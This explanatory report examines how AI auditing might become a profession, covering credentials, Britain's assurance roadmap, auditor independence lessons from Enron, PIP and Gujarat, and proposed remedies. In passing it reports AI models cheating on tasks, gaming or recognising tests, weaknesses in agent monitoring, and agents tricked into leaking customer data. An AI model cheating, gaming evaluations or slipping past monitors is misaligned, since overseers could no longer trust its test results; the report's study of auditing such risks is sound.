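From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor with access to experts in frontier safety, but no examination or licence yet certifies that expertise. Several professional bodies offer certificates in auditing or governing AI. Accountants argue that they already have the right methods, but research groups such as METR have done much of the best-known testing of frontier models.

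### What makes an occupation a profession

Members of a profession agree on what a practitioner must know and examine newcomers on it. They also have a code of conduct and a body that can discipline or expel people who break it. These take time to build, and the order matters, because nobody can write a fair exam before the field has agreed on what counts as competent work. A code of conduct also has little force if expelled members can keep practicing.

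Some governments protect a professional title, so anyone may do the work but only qualified people may use the title. Others reserve the work itself, as Britain does with dentistry. California's register of AI auditors comes closer to reserving the work, because from 2029 nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes certification from registration. People usually earn a certificate by training in a subject and passing an exam. An industry authority registers people by assessing the skills and experience they already have. Registration may therefore suit an evaluator who has spent five years testing models and doesn't need a beginner's course.

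### What auditors need to know

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and CDT asked people in the field what a profession would need. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on audits, model evaluations, standards or training. They broadly agreed on three areas of expertise:

- technical knowledge, especially of statistics and data science;
- law and policy, including the ability to turn a legal requirement into something a tester can measure;
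- risk management, which includes knowing when advice to a client would compromise a later audit.

The interviewees doubted that one person could master all three, and most preferred a team of specialists. Suppose a team audits the hospital tool that drafts medicine lists. A data scientist works out how many drafts to test, a lawyer checks which rules apply, and a risk specialist finds out who can switch the tool off after a bad result. The team still needs a pharmacist to recognise a dangerous dose. As one interviewee put it, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." The specialists also have to understand one another. If the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, the lawyer and the data scientist must agree on an error rate.

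Beyond these broad areas, interviewees disagreed about which activities count as assurance. Some with a background in financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for a precisely defined examination with consequences, while others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients.

The skills an auditor needs also depend on the system. An auditor of a conventional hiring model can use fairly settled methods for measuring bias. With a language model, a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a different answer, so the auditor has to know how to design and vary prompts. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating autonomous agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

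The interviewees also disagreed on who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. They generally wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to support certification in some form. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees had differing commercial interests. But the case for a neutral certifying body is fairly strong, because so many interviewees proposed their own organisations.

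Groves and colleagues propose modular certification, with separate tracks for subjects such as technical testing, risk management and law. Privacy professionals already work this way. They often start with a general certificate and can add one in health care. A hospital could then ask for a team whose members hold the testing, legal and medical modules between them. However, a small audit firm might have to hire more specialists than it can afford.

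### What the existing credentials test

Two of the better-known credentials for individuals come from ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, and the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. For organisations, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

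| Credential or standard | Who it is for | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | People who already hold a recognised auditing qualification | Knowledge of AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques | A practical demonstration that the holder can test a model |
| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | Anyone, with no experience required | Knowledge of relevant laws and standards, and of how to govern the development and use of AI | Practical skill in testing models or auditing other companies |
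| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop or use AI | Policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI | How accurate or safe a particular system is |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | The competence of their auditors and the way they run audits | Bodies that test models instead of management systems |

Both personal credentials rely on multiple-choice exams, which can show whether a candidate knows what a biased sample is. They are much less useful for showing whether the candidate would notice that a model's apparent failures came from a badly configured test. GPT-6 Astra missed such a problem in one of Epoch's tasks. Medicine and aviation address this by having trainees practise under supervision, but AI auditing has no standard way to do this.

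Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues were sceptical of ISO/IEC 42001 because it often checks whether a company has a process, not how well the company carries it out. One said that a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount. For example, two hospitals might each have a procedure for reviewing AI errors, but one reviews them every week and changes its tools, while the other files a report once a year. An auditor could find that both have the required procedure. The standard is still of some use, since an auditor can start faster at a company that already keeps a list of its AI systems and incidents.

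Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a body is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The UK government says the country's national accreditor was piloting accreditation for these certifiers in 2025. Schellman says it was the first certifier that the American accreditor ANAB approved to issue them. Audits of how companies manage AI therefore have a fairly complete chain of standard, certifier and accreditor.

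Certificates for individual auditors have weaker backing. The UK government found that none of the existing certificates were issued by organisations accredited by the national accreditor, and that their quality was hard to judge. Smaller bodies such as BABL AI and ForHumanity also train and certify auditors under their own programmes. A hospital that receives bids from auditors with different certificates has no easy way to rank them.

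### Britain's plan for a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance.

One option is to certify the processes that assurance firms use, such as a method for testing bias. Customers would then know what they were buying and could compare different firms' results more easily. But firms often combine methods to suit a client, and good practice is still changing. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided it cost too much.

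Accrediting AI audit firms would give customers a recognised mark of competence. But the firms offer such different services that general requirements would be hard to write, and few suitable standards exist.

Another option is to certify or register individual practitioners. The government judged this the most promising option in the near term and suggested starting with auditors, since auditing is more mature than most other assurance work. It also concluded that it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body, because nobody had yet defined the skills practitioners need.

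Research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Assurance firms were training auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. All audit roles required knowledge of risks, regulation and the relevant sector, but governance auditors needed stronger leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors needed a deeper understanding of complex systems.

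The government therefore planned a consortium to do the preparatory work, which launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for information technology. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Under the government's roadmap, it is also to map what information auditors need from their clients. Registration and certification would come later. BCS's chief executive describes them in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* as something the profession would "ultimately" hold.

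BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, BSI and the national accreditor among the consortium's members. Some members could gain from the profession they are designing. BSI sells certification, and BCS registers professionals and has called for AI assurance staff to register. Their experience is useful, and the Ada Lovelace Institute gives civil society a voice, but the consortium still has the problem of organisations proposing themselves.

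The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. The consortium was less than four months old at the time of the anniversary event advertised in techUK's *One year on* (2026), so it is too early to say whether its framework will help a client choose an auditor. Interest has meanwhile spread to essential services. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a trade association paper, treats skills as one of the things safe adoption there depends on.

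### The accountants' case

Accountants say their profession already has much of this. *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, says independent verification requires an examiner from outside the company, access to the underlying records, a standard set by someone else, and real consequences for a wrong opinion. Current AI assurance falls short on all four. The frameworks are voluntary, and companies decide what to disclose.

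The article also answers the common objection that AI changes too fast to audit. An accountant who audits a bank tests whether its controls on transactions are reliable, rather than checking every transaction. Similarly, an AI auditor could examine a model's training objectives and evaluation criteria without reading every output. A financial auditor who cannot see enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that no conclusion is possible. AI auditors could adopt this practice to stop companies from presenting a very limited review as a clean result.

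Accountants can also lose their licences. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points to the licensing regime that enforces their objectivity and independence. In Britain, ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* quotes its head of technology policy, who welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics because these match the accountants' own code. All these publications are written for accountants or on their behalf, and accountants stand to gain from the work.

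Their case is convincing for compliance audits like the one in Illinois. An accountant knows how to sample model releases, trace each approval and identify any models released before their tests had finished.

The comparison with a bank is less convincing for questions about how a model behaves. If payment software blocks every transfer that lacks two approvals, an auditor who has tested the block can be fairly sure that the payments had both approvals. A sensible training objective gives no similar assurance that a model will behave well. Gray Swan's tests showed that Claude Opus 5 cheats far more often than Claude Opus 5.5, which a review of Anthropic's procedures would probably not have revealed.

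### What technical evaluators add

Finding that difference requires someone to build realistic tasks, notice when a model is gaming them, and judge whether it has recognised the test. For some risks, the evaluator also needs a biologist or a specialist in computer attacks. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had a policy for monitoring its agents could have missed the weaknesses that the METR and Redwood Research employees found by examining the monitoring itself.

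*AI Accuracy*, a marketing page from the accounting firm Sensiba, states that accountants' standard reports on service companies focus on information technology controls and cannot independently validate a model's accuracy or bias. Sensiba instead offers a report on "agreed-upon procedures", for which the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. The findings can be precise, but a client can leave out checks whose results it would rather not know, such as how its tool treats older applicants.

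Technical evaluators have no common report format, no shared rules on conflicts of interest, and no professional body that can bar them from practice. An evaluator who is very good at making models fail may still be careless about recording evidence or too friendly with the client.

The large firms have started to hire or build both sets of skills. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that KPMG added services that monitor how AI agents behave. Clients can learn little about who did the testing from a firm's name on an audit report, so the report should list the team's qualifications.

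### An offering that combines the two

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers certification, audits and insurance for AI agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the joint certification combines two existing schemes. SOC 2 is a widely used report in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that includes adversarial tests at least every three months.

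Suppose a bank wants to buy an agent that answers customers' questions. It needs the results of both the SOC 2 work and the AIUC-1 tests, because neither covers what the other does. The SOC 2 work can show whether the vendor limits which of its employees can open customer records, and whether those limits held over the past six months. The AIUC-1 tests can show whether a customer can trick the agent into revealing someone else's balance.

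AICPA and AIUC claim that their AI assurance certification is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It has no track record yet. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is still in a pilot phase and should fully launch in early 2027.

The focus on "business risk" is also a limitation. KPMG describes the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1 as more than 250 security leaders from large American companies. They have good reason to care about leaked data and hijacked agents, but less reason to care about a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects, since the applicant is not their customer. KPMG joined the consortium when it had its own agent certified, so it will help shape a standard that it also has to meet.

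A familiar report doesn't guarantee careful work either. Accountants have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that a push for fast, high-volume SOC reports may reduce quality and objectivity. Adding tests of the agent won't help much if auditors rush the rest.

### Licensing the people who build AI

A rival proposal would put the professional duty on the engineers who build AI. Chinmayi Sharma, an American law professor, has argued that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that their profession should develop technical standards and discipline its members. Auditors usually arrive after the important design decisions, whereas licensed engineers would be present when those decisions were made. These engineers could refuse to approve unsafe work on the grounds that approving it might end their careers, and their employer could not simply give the job to someone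 without a licence.

BCS supports a milder version in Britain. The Engineering Council reports a BCS survey in which 82% of respondents wanted professional registration for people in high-impact AI roles, and 75% said they would trust an IT professional more who was on a public register and answered to a code of conduct. BCS recommends requiring registration for all public-sector technology jobs. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a similar call from BCS deputy president Emma Logan. The survey measures support for registration and gives no evidence that registered engineers build safer systems.

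Licensing works well for bridges because engineers have accepted ways to calculate whether a bridge will stand. A licensing board can compare the calculation with the design and discipline an engineer who skips it. No equivalent calculation shows that a language model will behave well. A board would also struggle to decide whose licence to withdraw, because large teams build these models and training can produce harmful behaviour that no one person chose.

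A narrower code would be easier to enforce. It could forbid engineers from falsifying test results or misleading auditors, and require them to report serious dangers. Such a code would make audits more reliable but wouldn't replace them, because licensed engineers would still depend on the company being audited for their salaries.

### Could credentials come too early?

Introducing a credential too early could lock in immature methods. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An exam that taught those tools would spread the faulty measures and give them professional authority. New York's law has already locked in one measure, the impact ratio, which doesn't reflect whether a tool picks good workers.

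Auditors' qualifications can go out of date, but how quickly depends on the subject. The statistical rule of three will still hold in ten years, and auditors will still need to choose random samples, keep records and disclose conflicts of interest. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities may be out of date within a year. A certification scheme could therefore examine the lasting skills once and make certificates in model testing expire quickly. British toxicologists renew their registration every five years, which would be far too slow for a module on AI agents.

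Waiting to define a competent auditor also carries a risk, because Illinois's audits begin in 2028 whether or not anyone has done so. Companies will choose among whoever offers the service. Some will prefer an undemanding auditor, and without a minimum qualification they will be able to find one.

Another risk is that experienced evaluators will ignore the new certificates. One told Groves and colleagues that many people "in the trenches" did not need another certificate. If only newcomers took the exam, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Registration based on past work would make it easier for experts to join, and their presence would make the register worth consulting.

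Requiring credentials could also shut out universities, charities and journalists. The Michigan researchers who exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model did not need an AI auditor's licence, and neither did the Cornell students who looked for New York's missing audits. Fees and requirements for commercial experience would favour large firms. One interviewee thought that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, were so demanding that the market had largely gone to the Big Four accounting firms.

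A rule can avoid most of this by requiring credentials only for audits that have legal effect and leaving everyone free to test products and publish the results. Access to models is harder to protect, because once a register of auditors exists, a developer could refuse to show its models to anyone who is not on it. Critics could then test only the public product. Regulators could counter this by letting nonprofit groups register based on their published work, at a reduced fee, and by forbidding developers to require commercial experience for access.

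## What keeps auditors honest?

Even a well-qualified auditor may have reasons to write a lenient report. In most audit markets, the auditee chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The people a false report would harm, such as patients or investors, are not parties to the contract.

Suppose an auditor charges an AI developer $1 million a year and expects to keep the client for ten years. If the auditor writes a damaging report, it could lose $10 million in future fees, and more if other developers hear about the report and avoid the firm. A lenient report could ruin the auditor's reputation, but only if somebody finds out the report was wrong.

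This matters even if the auditor isn't corrupt. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the American energy company Enron. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it stood to lose both if it upset Enron's managers. Andersen was also judging its own work, because it had advised on some of the separate partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts.

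The pressure on Andersen affected its audits of Enron years before Enron collapsed. In 1997 Andersen's auditors proposed corrections of $51 million, which would have cut Enron's profit for the year by about half. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. In early 2001, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to its methods, Andersen removed the expert from its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen soon lost its clients and gave up auditing.

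### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system, which allowed the implants to carry the CE mark. For years PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors never tested an implant or read the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

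TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it, and the case doesn't show that the auditor was lenient to keep a client. But it had little reason to investigate further. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records unless they had evidence that a product might break the rules. Newer EU device rules require a surprise audit at least once every five years.

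### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew the aircraft better than any outsider, but Boeing set their pay and decided their promotions.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. Key FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change, so they did not look again at what would happen if the sensor failed. The sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

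In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with that work. An expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's managers still had ways to retaliate against these employees, for example through pay.

No single reform would have prevented all of these failures. A ban on consulting would have removed half of Andersen's income from Enron, but PIP could have kept hiding its silicone until someone made a surprise visit. The FAA, however, would have learned little about Boeing's software change from a surprise visit to the factory.

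### What changed after Enron

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. It bars them from selling most consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, and a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

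The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for money. Every year it inspects each firm with at least 100 listed clients, which in practice means six firms, and publishes a report on each.

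Congress did not change the basic arrangement, in which a company pays its auditor and can replace it. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea.

### Did the PCAOB improve audits?

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied how investors responded to companies' earnings announcements. Oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could separate its effect from general changes in the market. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This is good evidence about credibility but only indirect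 evidence about accuracy. Investors have a financial reason to judge well, but the existence of a new regulator could also have reassured them.

In the PCAOB's own inspections, staff also saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the six largest firms did better in the reports published in August.

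A fall in the number of faults found in audits could mean that auditors are making fewer or that inspectors are catching fewer. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) credits oversight with a substantial improvement in audits since 2002, but raises the possibility that the SEC or the PCAOB's new board is now trying to dilute the findings, at least for the largest and most politically influential firms. In June, the board's new chair set out plans to revamp the inspections, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. Researchers could test the suspicion with a measure that the inspectors don't control, such as how often companies later have to correct their accounts.

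Supervisors can have conflicts of interest too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect at the firm, partly by hiring former PCAOB employees. KPMG staff then reviewed the paperwork for some of those audits again. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution from its pipes and chimneys.

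The scheme's rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to practise. But Duflo and colleagues found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules in 2009 and 2010:

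- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

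The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, engineers repeated readings at a sample of these factories as well, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of the factories as over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory as within the limit.

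Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain the change. But some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same factories.

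About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of it was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

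Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. Their finding about false reports is much firmer than these figures or their estimate of the fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers.

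### Gujarat after the trial

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. Software now chooses the auditor, and factories pay a fixed price. The results have been less encouraging than the trial's. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the audit reports of 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. The chapter *Other important issues* in CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat describes mismatches between the auditors' readings and the board's own data. Only six of the audit reports estimated a site's total air emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not questioned the gaps, and the public could not see the reports.

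The CAG's findings show that an independent auditor can still produce a poor report if nobody reads it critically. They don't show that random assignment stopped working, because the CAG did not measure how often auditors lied, and these sites included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the factories in the trial.

India has not adopted Gujarat's approach nationally. Its 2025 rules let companies hire their own environmental auditors, although the authorities can also appoint them. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules forbid auditors to have other ties to the company but don't mention the conflict of interest that arises when the company pays them.

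### Remedies proposed for AI

For auditors of frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The table compares these and other remedies.

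| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Developers pay into a fund, which pays auditors a set rate | Auditors still have to please developers if developers choose them |
| Assigned auditors | An outside body picks the auditor | Few teams have the right skills |
| Rotation | Developers must change auditors every few years | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from the start |
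| Cooling-off periods | People must wait before moving between auditor and auditee | Scarce experts may avoid auditing |
| Disclosure | Auditors publish their fees and other ties to the auditee | Readers can't tell whether a conflict affected the report |
| PCAOB-style supervisor | A separate body inspects auditors' work and can bar them | Politicians and large audit firms may put pressure on it |
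| Audit standards board | A permanent body keeps the rules for audits up to date | Somebody else has to check that auditors follow them |

Gujarat's old audit system already had rotation and the threat of losing a licence, but most of its particulate readings were still suspiciously close to the limit. Those safeguards did little when factories could choose a lenient auditor and nobody checked the readings. This is a reason to put assignment, payment and re-checks first.

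Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, where the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, all trained to take the same measurements. Very few teams can evaluate a frontier model, and a lottery might send specialists in biological weapons to examine a company's computer security. An outside body could instead draw from a shortlist of suitable teams. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI developer would.

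Re-checks would need to change as well. A supervisor of AI auditors would do better to repeat a few tests and interviews from every audit than to re-check one report in five. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and engineers repeated each with a probability of 20%, they had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one. An AI auditor might sign only one report a year, so a supervisor who re-checked one report in five would miss a false one 80% of the time. Developers would also have to keep a copy of the audited model, since the supervisor might otherwise test a newer version.

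Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier. Engineers can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but evaluators may disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check would encourage auditors to report whatever they expected the second evaluator to think. A bonus limited to facts, such as whether a test gives the same score when repeated, would be safer.

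### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until it exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. If AI companies provided most of that money, the assessors would face the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

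Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, focus more on the rules auditors follow. They argue that a fixed standard soon goes out of date, because an audit designed for ChatGPT at its release would have missed the image features and new models added within about a year. Their proposed board would keep revising the standards and consult developers, auditors, governments and the public as it did so. It would also have auditors examine a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models. They want the board to be independent because standards an industry writes for itself tend to serve the industry.

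BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, agrees that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards and a framework for auditors' conduct. It concludes that legislators should not require third-party audits of private companies' AI yet, and that international standards bodies should do the groundwork first. Those bodies have experience and broad membership, but the delays to the EU's AI standards show how long their process can take. However, if a board revised its rules every few months, buyers would struggle to compare audits done under different versions. The board could make this easier by keeping its rules on evidence and independence stable and revising only the technical tests.

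A standards board and a supervisor could be the same organisation. The PCAOB writes auditing standards and inspects the firms that must follow them, so its inspectors can report rules that don't work.

### California's rules on changing sides

California's AB 1405, the law that will register AI auditors from 2029, shows how legislators weighed independence against the shortage of experts. An earlier draft, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

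The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, no longer bars people who work on an audit from taking a job with the auditee afterwards, even the day after they finish. They may not seek, negotiate or accept one while they are taking part in the audit. The other bar remains but is narrower. An audit firm may not assign someone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it.

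Under the final text, an engineer who leaves an AI developer's billing department for an audit firm can help audit the developer's safety tests straight away. That seems reasonable, since the engineer had nothing to do with those tests. The change also removes an ambiguity in the draft, which defined an auditor as a person or a company. Someone could have argued that a firm the auditee "employed" for one year's audit was barred from doing the next.

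Dropping the other bar is harder to defend. It makes auditing more attractive, because few experts would take a job that shut them out of a leading AI company for a year. The draft would also have needed an exception to California's general ban on contracts that stop people from changing jobs. But an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient even if the two never discuss a job, and the final rule covers only what people do and say. A compromise would be to apply the 12-month bar only to those who lead an audit or sign the report, since they have the most influence over its conclusion. Most junior staff could then move freely.

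The act lets the auditee pay the auditor a reasonable fee. It also exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow those of their profession, so two auditors doing the same job may work under different rules.

Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, and they may not punish employees who report misconduct. The state may investigate when somebody complains, but the act does not set up routine inspections like the PCAOB's. A developer that received a lenient report would have no reason to complain about it, and the act does not require anyone else to see it. Detecting lenient audits would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers inside the audit firm.

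### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Manheim and colleagues argue that current approaches to AI auditing "can be actively harmful". They warn that a company's internal audits easily become "safety-washing", which makes the company look safe without making it safer, and that industry-led audits undermine more serious efforts.

A weak audit does harm mainly when it leads people to drop other safeguards. Imagine 100 AI tools for hospitals, of which 20 are unsafe. Without any audits, hospitals test the tools themselves and catch half of the unsafe ones, so 10 reach patients. Now add a weak audit that catches only 2 of the 20. If hospitals keep testing, they catch half of the remaining 18, so 9 reach patients instead of 10. If hospitals stop testing because the tools are certified, all 18 reach patients.

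PIP comes close to the second case, since surgeons and patients had no practical way to test the silicone and relied on the CE mark. In Gujarat, by contrast, the old audits misled almost nobody, because the regulator thought them so unreliable that it hardly used them. The main harm was wasted money and a lost chance to catch polluters.

The Communications of the ACM article from ForHumanity, which develops audit schemes for AI, defends auditing by calling Enron an extreme outlier among thousands of uneventful audits. But an uneventful audit may mean that the company was honest or that the auditor missed something. In Gujarat, 93% of the particulate audits looked uneventful before the engineers repeated the readings.

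The danger of false credibility is a strong reason to limit what auditors can claim in a certificate. A hospital is less likely to stop testing if auditors state plainly in their report which risks they did not examine. Regulators can also refuse to relax their own checks until someone has measured how often the audits are wrong.

Gujarat's audits were very bad, but the same firms gave much more honest reports once someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them properly and checked their work. This weakens the case for doing without audits until they are good.

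## Should governments, private firms or insurers do the checking?

In Gujarat, private firms measured the pollution and a public board punished the polluters. For AI, governments could instead test the most dangerous systems themselves or license private regulators to do it. Insurers could also refuse to cover a company until an auditor had examined its AI. The best choice depends on the risk. The case for public testers is good where a mistake could be catastrophic and the evidence is secret, but they would struggle to check every hiring tool and hospital chatbot. Insurers can help most with losses that are common enough to price and that a court would make someone pay for.

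| Design | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Who can stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing | The government | Government staff, or specialists they appoint | The government, if the law gives it that power |
| Regulatory market | The government | A licensed private regulator, which the developer picks | The private regulator can withdraw its approval, and the government can then penalise the developer |
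| Voluntary certification | The certifier, within limits that the state sets | The certifier | Nobody, though the developer can lose its certificate |
| Compulsory insurance | Mostly the insurer | The insurer, or an auditor it trusts | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| Public purchasing | The agency that is buying | An auditor who meets the contract's terms | Nobody, though the agency can refuse to buy |

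### When public bodies do the work themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and computer security for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

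Public bodies tended to do more of the checking in industries that were dominated by a few companies and rated high on four measures: how uncertain the industry's risks are, how badly it could harm outsiders, how costly its claims are to verify and how sensitive the evidence is. In aviation, public bodies take part at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors.

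From these cases the researchers derived a three-step logic for deciding who should carry out an audit:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or the evidence is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints.
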